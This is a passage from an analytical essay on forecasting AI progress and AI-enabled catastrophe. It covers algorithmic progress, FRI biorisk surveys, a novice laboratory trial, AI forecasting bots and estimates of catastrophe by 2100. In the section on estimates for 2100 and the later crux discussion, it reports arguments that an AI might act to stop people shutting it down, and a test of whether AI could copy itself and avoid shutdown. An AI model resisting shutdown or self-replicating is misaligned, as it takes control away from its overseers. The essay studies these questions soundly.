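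This error matters more when companies add computing power slowly. On the 2025 figures, computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase in effective computation takes nine years if algorithms improve by 30% a year and just under six if they improve by 200%. If hardware growth slowed to 40% a year, it would take 23 years with the slower algorithmic improvement and just under ten with the faster. A forecast that expects spending to level off, as any forecast running to the 2050s must at some point, is therefore very sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement.

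Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She later moved her median to 2040. It is too early to call the 2050s forecast a failure, since human-level AI is still disputed and the date is decades away, but the growth rate can be checked, and it was far too low.

The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several-fold a year for the main stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates and finds that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is about a three- to fourfold improvement a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead estimates how fast the computation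 needed to match what earlier models could already do is falling. It forecasts about a 20-fold fall in the next year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. This catch-up rate matters for misuse because it determines how soon people outside the leading companies can train a dangerous model. A hundredfold fall in the computation needed takes about four years at threefold a year and about 18 months at 20-fold.

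Algorithmic progress mainly explains why long-range forecasts based on computing power predicted dates that were too late. It is less useful for explaining the other misses. The virology survey's respondents were probably not calculating effective computation, and a trend in test scores already includes past improvements in algorithms.

### Why the laboratory trial does not fit

Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In Active Site's trial, their median forecast of the success rate for novices with AI was about five times the actual rate. The trial used existing models, so most of the explanations above don't apply to it.

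A better account has to separate the quality of a model's answers from how much they help a person who must ask for them, understand them, obtain the right materials and do the work by hand. The quality of the answers has improved faster than most people expected. Developers can run a written test thousands of times and train their next model on similar problems, while a laboratory attempt can take days and may fail for unclear reasons. Progress on written tests should therefore be faster than progress in practical help, and a forecaster who treats test scores as a measure of practical help will expect too much.

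People seem to underestimate AI where a model can do the task alone on a computer, and to be more likely to overestimate a technology whose progress depends on manual work, equipment and waiting time. Forecasts were too low for some real-world measures as well as for tests, including AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI, but most of that use needs only a computer. The 2022 forecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, which need equipment and construction.

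That account was developed after the fact and relies on one large laboratory trial, so it should be tested. If it is right, forecasts made in 2026 will again be too low for new written tests, but not for a repeat of the trial. A result far above the 7% that respondents expected from a repeat would be strong evidence against it.

### Measure first, then draw the trend

The easiest improvement is to test current models before surveying anyone, and to show forecasters how the models scored and how the people they are being compared with scored. This would probably have removed much of the error in the virology survey. The test has to be ready in time and still hard enough to be informative. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release, and recommend permanent funding for independent evaluators who keep writing new ones and hold some questions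 back. Testing first would still leave out models that companies have not released.

The 2022 tournament gave reason to show forecasters a simple extrapolation before they answer, though showing them several would be better. For Tier 4, the straight line and the log-odds line differed by nine points, so seeing both would at least have warned a forecaster that the choice of curve mattered. Trend models need checking too, and their parts can be checked long before their conclusions. Cotra's 30% could have been revised within a year or two, without waiting for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to routinely test the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with outcomes.

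### Pool fewer forecasters and ask more often

Averaging several forecasts cancels out individual mistakes but leaves the shared ones. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance to 55% of an individual's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 50%. Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias, which forecasters seem to have had on AI test scores. Adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast less accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots about matched a team of professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots did clearly worse. For AI milestones, adding a few people who think differently is probably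 more useful than adding a few hundred more who read the same news.

Repeating surveys helps with out-of-date knowledge. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI comes in the late 2020s, and they propose tracking several indicators continuously. They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Fixed triggers guard against updating too slowly but not against overreacting, which FRI's respondents may have done after they learned the laboratory result.

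Forecasters can also choose questions that will show, by a fixed date, whether they were too slow or too fast. *Hurtling through 2026* pairs an easier and a harder task in each of five categories, and gives AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

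### AI forecasting systems

An AI forecasting system is usually one or more language models with software that searches the news, splits a question into smaller ones and combines several separate estimates. These systems improved quickly. De Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close. He has been working with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.

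Metaculus runs the most direct comparison, putting the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) and to bots, which cannot see the Pros' answers. The ten bots that do best on other questions form the bot team. On a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability), so a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
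|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If all the questions were yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did, and −0.26 would mean about 0.26% less. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. But the spring comparison used only 99 questions, and its 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so either side could have a modest lead. In the summer, the four best individual forecasters were still human.

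In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027. The bots drew almost level in the season already under way at the time, so AI may pass the Pros sooner than projected, though the Pros have not yet lost. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it, and notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

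The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paper *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one had ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. The human score still dated from 2024, so FRI had to adjust for the difficulty of questions the superforecasters never saw. It planned a new human round for the autumn.

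Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the more serious doubt that some of the platform questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little judgment, and that systems may simply copy the market price. An older model's forecasts had matched those prices almost perfectly. *The copier line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but most questions about dangerous AI capabilities have no market price to copy.

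Low cost is the strongest reason to use these systems. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars for an answer in ten minutes. An organisation could ask about a hundred milestones every week and investigate any forecasts that changed. That would solve the problem of infrequent surveys, if the forecasts were good.

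Nobody has shown that AI systems would do better on the questions that matter most here. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary questions. FRI's staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Policy questions are even harder because they are about causes. For example, a recession may be more likely if one party wins an election, but only because a weakening economy helped that party win. To study this, FRI uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Researchers can't run the same experiment on real history, though skill at the game may not carry over to the real world.

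AI forecasters' long-range skill is also unknown, because the Metaculus Cup covers about four months and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their predictions over years. They have also made the same errors as humans about AI itself, such as the low estimate for the Millennium problems. FRI's staff told Alexander that telling a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix this, because the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each.

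## What the fivefold risk increase means now that its condition is met

In FRI's survey of winter 2024–25, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team. AI had matched it by April 2025, but that does not necessarily mean the risk is now 1.5%. TIME came close to saying the risk had risen that much when it reported on the survey, writing that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely" than a year earlier. It added that very rare events are hard to forecast and that the respondents had misjudged AI progress.

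Both of the survey's numbers were forecasts for 2028, one of them with an added assumption, so the fivefold increase is not a rise from one year to another. The risk also did not jump when SecureBio published the scores. If OpenAI's o1 had already matched the best team, the condition was already met while most respondents were answering. The scores gave people a reason to change their estimates, but it is less clear by how much.

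### What the two numbers imply together

Suppose first that a single forecaster gave both answers. Write M for AI meeting the condition by early 2026 and H for an epidemic in 2028. On the earlier calculation, 0.3% overall and 1.5% with M leave M at most a 20% chance, or about 8% if she puts the risk without M at 0.2%. If she puts it at 0.25%, the chance is only 4%:

P(M) = (P(H) − P(H | not M)) / (P(H | M) − P(H | not M)) = (0.3 − 0.25) / (1.5 − 0.25) = 0.04

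The lower figures are more realistic because people could cause an epidemic without AI's help. "Not M" also includes the case where AI matches the virologists in late 2026 or 2027, which is early enough to affect the risk in 2028.

If she then learns that M has happened, and nothing else important, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%. She can't keep it at 0.3% on the grounds that she already knew AI was improving, because 0.3% was only consistent with at least an 80% chance that M would not happen in time.

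But the survey's numbers are medians, and no single respondent need have given both. In this invented group, each person's forecasts obey the formula:

| Forecaster | Chance of M | Risk with M | Risk without M | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| B | 5% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| C | 50% | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.3% |

The median risks with M and overall are the same as in the survey, but the median chance of M is 50%, far above the supposed ceiling of 20%. Nobody in the group puts the risk with M at five times the overall risk. The ratio is 1.3 for A, 15 for B and 1.6 for C. The real respondents may have been much more alike than these three, but "fivefold" is one median divided by another, so it may not describe what a typical expert believed.

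### Evidence and cause

The milestone could increase risk directly. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the survey study, told TIME that AI could make the expertise needed to start a pandemic accessible to "many, many more people". An expert who had this in mind would have raised her forecast because AI could give amateurs advice they can't get now.

She could also have raised it without believing that. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, jokes that people who read his blog are more likely to be charming and good-looking, but only because of the sort of person who reads it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that if P(A | B) is 0.9, someone who observes B should expect A with 90% confidence, but can't infer from this how likely A would be if someone brought B about. A company could bring about M by training a model narrowly to pass the virology test, and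 the risk of an epidemic would hardly change.

If an expert instead read an early pass as a sign of fast AI progress in general, that alone could have produced a fivefold increase. Suppose she gives very fast AI progress a 10% chance, and puts the epidemic risk at 2% if it happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is then 0.29%. She also gives M a 50% chance under very fast progress and a 2% chance otherwise, and thinks M has no effect on the risk. If M happens, the probability of very fast progress rises from 10% to 74%, and her forecast rises to 1.5%.

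How much the forecast should rise depends largely on why AI met the condition. A model had outscored the median virologist ten months before the survey opened. If our expert had known this, she might have given M a 90% chance under very fast progress and 50% otherwise. M would then have been only weak evidence about AI in general, and her forecast would have risen only to about 0.4%. She could decline to move to 1.5% without being inconsistent, since she would have learned that the test was a worse sign of fast progress than she had assumed.

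This doesn't justify staying at 0.4% in late 2026, though. She now has plenty of direct evidence about AI progress, including the near-completion of FrontierMath four years before most experts expected it. If she concludes from this evidence that very fast progress is 70% likely, the risk is 1.4% by her own numbers. She could still revise the 2% risk she attached to fast progress, which was a guess about how much practical help better models would give people.

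Better questions would have shown whether the milestone itself raises the risk or is only evidence that the risk is higher. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports a suggestion from FRI staff that a causal forecast can be built from many conditional ones, by changing one variable while holding the others fixed. FRI could have asked for the risk with and without the milestone, first assuming that AI progress was otherwise fast and then that it was slow. In the example above, the milestone would make no difference in either case. People tire of answering such questions long before they have covered every relevant variable, so the suggestion is meant for AI systems that make forecasts. At least one company is trying something like it, but nobody has studied how well it works.

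### Safeguards since the survey

The experts' lower forecast of 0.4% assumed private, well-protected models and a legal duty to screen DNA orders. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections in 2025, but anyone can now download a model that beats the experts on the test's text-only questions, so the assumption that models are private does not hold.

The United States also seems to lack the screening law. TIME reported in 2025 that companies had no legal duty to screen the sequences they were asked to make, and Harvard's Belfer Center wants the government to require universal screening. The present situation, which the experts were not asked about, is therefore somewhere between the one they rated at 1.5% and the one they would have considered well protected.

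### What people said after the milestone

TIME reported that FRI planned to survey the same experts again and expected this to take months, but no result appears to have been published. The closest substitute is the panel of 77 that FRI surveyed about Active Site's laboratory trial. Active Site approached FRI in August 2025, four months after SecureBio published the test scores, so the panel answered after the condition had publicly been met.

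The panel's median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Since three-quarters of the panel answered 1% or less, at most a quarter could have answered 1.5%.

After learning that AI had not detectably helped the novices, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial started with lower forecasts, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

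Comparing 0.3% with the earlier 1.5% is risky, because the forecasts came from different groups of people. The first survey's headline numbers came from experts alone, while superforecasters made up almost two-fifths of the later panel. The later survey also used a different definition of harm, which covered any human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Adding the damage criterion can only make the event more likely, so it can't explain why the later forecast was so much lower.

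FRI also asked the later panel to imagine that Active Site repeated its trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Share of novices who complete the core tasks with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% (about the same as in 2025) | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the 25% scenario, 5% of novices succeed without AI, so AI makes a novice five times as likely to succeed. FRI describes the resulting increase in risk as twofold. Measured from the 0.2% risk the panel estimated after learning the real result, the increase would be 3.5-fold. Either way, the later panel expected a fivefold gain in a real laboratory to raise risk by less than the first panel had expected from a score on a written test.

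The two panels' forecasts were much closer for the strongest form of practical help. In the first survey, the median expert's forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the second, it was 1.3% if half of the novices completed the trial's core tasks. Making influenza virus is harder than completing the trial's three separate tasks with a harmless virus, but the similar forecasts suggest that the panels did not differ much on how dangerous skilled amateurs would be. They seem to have differed more on what to infer about amateurs' skills from a high test score.

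### Better evidence, or a threshold set aside

A charitable account is that people updated sensibly. They saw that a model could outscore virologists without any visible rise in misuse, that companies had added protections, and later that novices in a laboratory gained little from the same models. On this account, the 1.5% was an honest guess about a hypothetical situation that people found less alarming once it arrived.

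The laboratory trial can explain why the later panel's forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but not why it hadn't already risen, because the panel gave its 0.3% before it knew the trial's result. When it gave that figure, the panel believed that AI already gave novices substantial practical help, and it knew or could have known that AI had matched the virologists. Its forecast was still the same as the one the first panel had given before either had happened.

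That looks more like people setting a threshold aside once AI has crossed it. A capability that seems alarming in 2033 becomes ordinary once it is in a product people have used for six months. If this happens each time, conditional forecasts are useless as warnings, because a policymaker who waits for the condition to be met will find that experts no longer think it matters.

A third possibility is that the hypothetical question itself pushes answers up. The later panel's forecasts are weak evidence for this. When the median respondent expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI, the median risk estimate was 0.3%. When FRI told people to imagine a trial in which 25% succeeded, the median estimate was 0.7%. The cases differ, because the imagined trial used newer models and had fewer successes without AI. But people may well give a specific danger more weight when they are told to imagine it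 than when it is one of many things they believe. The same effect could have inflated the 1.5%. If so, that figure was never a considered view for the experts to abandon.

We can't tell from the published medians which account is right. A repeat survey of the original 46 experts would help a lot, especially if FRI asked anyone who stayed near 0.3% what had changed their mind. For the laboratory trial, FRI has already recorded how respondents say they would react to each result. If 25% of novices succeed with AI in a repeat of the trial and the same respondents then give 0.2%, the charitable account will be hard to defend.

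Opinion outside the surveys doesn't favour either number. In August, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) described the size of the risk as "hotly debated by experts". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the disagreement to limited evidence, since no AI-enabled attack on the feared scale has happened. Researchers at Imperial College London told Pickover, in *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*, that the next pandemic is more likely to come from a virus that already exists, though they expect the barriers to engineering a virus to fall. Their ranking may be right, but it is compatible with a yearly risk from human causes of either 0.3% or 1.5%.

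### Starting from people instead of test scores

Righetti's model avoids some of these problems because it estimates how many people could and would carry out an attack, and represents AI as a change to particular parts of that estimate. It covers only "lone wolf" attacks, by one to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation, and counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies the number of trained people by the share who could make a virus, the share who could overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would start an epidemic. Multiplying the result by the likely number of deaths gives the expected harm.

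Righetti's AI scenario has two conditions. A randomized trial must find that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points, and expert judges must give high marks to attack plans that people wrote with AI's help. He estimates that if both conditions are met, the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The table compares his risk estimates with FRI's.

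| Estimate | Condition | Starting risk | Risk if the condition is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| First FRI survey, experts | AI matches the best virology team | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Later FRI panel | 25% of novices succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | AI adds 10 points to graduates' success and helps with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | Same as Righetti's | 0.1% | 0.6% |

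Righetti's increase is nearly sevenfold, larger than the first survey's, but AI has not been shown to meet his conditions. Active Site's trial, which Hong and colleagues describe as the largest public one of its kind, found a success rate 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, on work that was easier than making influenza. Someone using Righetti's model therefore has no reason yet to raise their estimate from 0.15% to 1.0%, though a trial with newer models might provide one. Someone who took the first survey's numbers literally would have raised theirs to 1.5% in April 2025.

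One strong result may also matter less than it seems to. In Righetti's model, if 10% of graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year, because most people would still not try and many who did would fail at other stages. If the share of graduates who try also rose to one in a million, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. Matching the virologists on a troubleshooting test is only indirect evidence about the share of graduates who could make a virus, and it isn't evidence about the other quantities.

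The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the least certain inputs have the most influence. Righetti's AI scenario assumes that graduates would be twice as likely to try, because success would look more achievable. On his central values, removing that assumption would cut the risk in the scenario by around two-fifths. His reviewers' medians were close to his own, but they had read a draft of his reasoning first, and on several inputs some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. A laboratory trial could narrow the range for how many people are able to make a virus, but not for how many would want to. Righetti notes that any better data on that may be held privately by national-security agencies.

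## Do missed capability forecasts discredit estimates of catastrophe?

The 0.3% and 1.5% forecasts each cover a single year. In its 2022 tournament, FRI also asked for the chance that AI or an engineered disease would kill a large part of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters and experts underestimated AI test scores only two years ahead, so readers may naturally doubt their forecasts for 2100.

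### The estimates for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median AI estimates come from Hadshar, the biological ones from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

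| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The biological estimates deserve less weight than the AI ones. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. FRI also kept these questions out of the team discussions because it feared people would come up with dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer.

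Participants with low estimates of AI catastrophe argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach, and people would defend themselves. Some also doubted that existing methods would lead to sufficiently advanced AI. Those with high estimates thought that an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, that it would have many possible ways to kill people, and that it might need to succeed only once. Participants with low estimates also cited the poor record of predictions about advanced AI, and those with high estimates replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

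Most teams expected technology to let more people do dangerous work on engineered pathogens. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen both deadly and contagious enough, and about how likely anyone was to use one successfully. Many forecasters saw little use in a weapon that is costly to develop and can't be aimed. Others thought it might appeal to states without nuclear weapons, or to groups that want to kill as many people as possible.

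### From slow forecasts to low estimates

These forecasters expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. The argument against their low estimates of catastrophe is that more capable AI makes catastrophe more likely, so by underestimating capabilities they also underestimated the risk.

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on written tests, but not on everything a catastrophe would require. In the laboratory trial, they expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did. Engineering an epidemic requires laboratory work, so an estimate of that risk that includes this kind of error would be too high.

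The forecasters themselves accepted that capable AI raises the risk. After the tournament, FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or a change just as profound. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, according to Hadshar. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because some participants skipped this survey.)

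These answers roughly limit how much of the gap between superforecasters and experts a mistake about timing can explain. A superforecaster who has become certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 should move to about 1%, which is still only half of the experts' estimate without that assumption. The rest of the gap comes from different views of what happens once AGI exists. The limit is a little too low for a superforecaster who now expects AGI around 2030, since that leaves 70 years for something to go wrong before 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave 3% for extinction by 2200, so someone expecting it that early might reasonably settle between 1% and 3%.

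The argument also assumes that people gave low estimates of catastrophe because they expected slow progress. If they had other reasons, correcting their view of AI progress will not change the estimates much.

### Does accuracy go with a view of the risk?

If participants gave low estimates of catastrophe because they expected AI capabilities to advance slowly, the least accurate participants should tend to have given the lowest estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

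This test is weaker than it looks. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so poor forecasts about hydrogen could offset good ones about the MATH benchmark. Luck also strongly affects a score based on 38 questions, which obscures real relationships. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14, and FRI would probably have missed it. The result rules out a strong link between general accuracy and views of the risk, but a modest one could exist.

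On AI questions alone, the experts were both more accurate and more worried than the superforecasters. If the four AI outcomes are counted as a single surprise, the experts' better record favours them by about three to one. Weighting the two groups' estimates of the probability of AI extinction in that ratio gives 2.3%, six times the superforecasters' figure. But this weighting assumes that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting whether AI will kill people, which also depends on politics, war and logistics. FRI had also recruited some of the experts for their interest in existential risk, and those experts may have been worried for reasons unrelated to their forecasting skill.

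Reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, gives the opposite result. The five AI experts who did best at it gave a median probability of 0.24% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Five people is a tiny sample, but whether the most skilled forecasters gave higher or lower estimates depends on which skill is used to rank them.

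Other results suggest that the long-run estimates did not come mainly from views about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. A belief that the world is fragile would raise all three estimates, whereas a belief in fast AI progress would not by itself make anyone more worried about nuclear war. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and feel freer to do so when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. That could apply to sceptics too, since someone who gives a very low estimate for 2100 is equally safe from embarrassment.

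### Eight weeks looking for a question that would settle it

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked directly for the source of the disagreement. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants debated and looked for cruxes, meaning questions, usually ones that will resolve by 2030, whose answers should change someone's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

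The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours and lowered theirs from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

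One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer should close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many other AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux. This weakens the argument that missed forecasts discredit estimates of catastrophe, because most of the misses concerned such progress.

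But the 5% is an average over what participants expected to happen, and the sceptics may have been wrong about that. According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the sceptics gave the METR finding only about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09% to be consistent. So they expected the question to change their estimate very little, even though it could raise it tenfold. If they underestimated this capability as much as superforecasters underestimated progress on the Olympiad, that increase is more likely than they thought. Even then, their estimate would be 1%, still far below 20%.

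The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon the world would change as a result. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

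The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. This list is broader than existential catastrophe, so some of the agreement comes from the change of question. But the sceptics clearly thought AI could become dangerous, though they expected this to take much longer.

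That partly restores the argument. Many sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the same assumption probably led superforecasters to underestimate AI test scores. Its failure there is a reason to doubt the sceptics' forecast of 2450, but a limited one, because getting from very capable AI to AI that runs the world involves factories, armies and governments. On questions closer to that transition, such as jobs and laboratory work, forecasters have been about right or have expected too much from AI.

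The project's organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so we can't use its results to estimate how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. The results are better evidence about what the two groups disagree on.

### Why waiting will not settle it

The obvious way to check an estimate is to see what happens. This hardly works for small probabilities. Take the two yearly forecasts of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, 0.3% and 1.5%. A year without one has a probability of 99.7% on the first forecast and 98.5% on the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.012. To get evidence of ten to one in favour of 0.3%, we would need n quiet years in a row, where

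(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ = 10

n = ln 10 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 190

Ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower forecast by only about 1.13 to one, because even the higher forecast, a yearly risk of 1.5%, gives an 86% chance of that outcome. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, enough to offset the evidence from 133 years without one. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, which nobody expects of a risk that depends on AI.

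The estimates for 2100 are no easier to check. Nobody would be left to score the extinction forecasts after an extinction, and a century without an AI catastrophe would favour the superforecasters' 2.13% over the experts' 12% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11 to one.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest partly testing estimates of catastrophe by checking whether the same reasoning gives the right frequency for smaller, more common disasters. The tournament included questions about such disasters. The median biorisk expert expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected two. If such attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none by 2050 is 3% on the experts' forecast and 14% on the superforecasters'. A period without any would therefore favour the superforecasters' forecast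 by four to one, and this test would take 28 years instead of centuries.

An attack that kills 1,000 people would not show whether the experts or the superforecasters were right about extinction, because it may have little in common with one that kills billions. The experts' answers were inconsistent across these scales. They expected more attacks with over 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with over 100,000, and yet they put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times higher. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with the particular routes, or that they had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

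### When the reasoning behind a number is wrong

Ord and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different problem. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what the report claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

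Most reports have a greater than one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss a physics paper that was central to the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. That paper put the yearly risk of disaster below two in a billion, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

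The argument was flawed because it relied on the Earth and the stars having survived similar natural collisions, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Two researchers pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion, lower than the original, which shows that a flawed argument can overstate a risk.

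The same formula can be applied to the tournament, using the experts' estimates for the case in which the superforecasters' reasoning is wrong. The superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the experts put it at 0.02%. With a 5% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning is flawed:

- by 2030, the estimate is 0.95 × 0.0001% + 0.05 × 0.02% ≈ 0.0011%, or 11 times the original
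- by 2100, it is 0.95 × 0.38% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 0.51%, or about a third more than the original

The adjustment for flawed reasoning is large only when the first estimate is tiny. Missed capability forecasts are a reason to think the chance of flawed reasoning is higher than 5%. If that chance were 30%, the estimate for 2100 would be about 1.2%.

Applying the formula to superforecasters' estimates could count the same doubt twice. The report in Ord and colleagues' example gives the result of a calculation, which can't include the chance that the calculation is wrong. But FRI asked for estimates that took everything into account, so a careful superforecaster would already have allowed for being wrong about AI. The formula should raise her estimate only if she had allowed too little. The misses on MATH and the Olympiad suggest that many superforecasters had allowed too little for error, at least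 about AI progress.

#### The objection that it proves too much

If a possible flaw is enough to raise an estimate, someone could use the same argument to raise any small probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Almost any doubt about the physics would imply a vastly higher probability, and it is hard to see what the physicist could say to make that doubt small enough to ignore.

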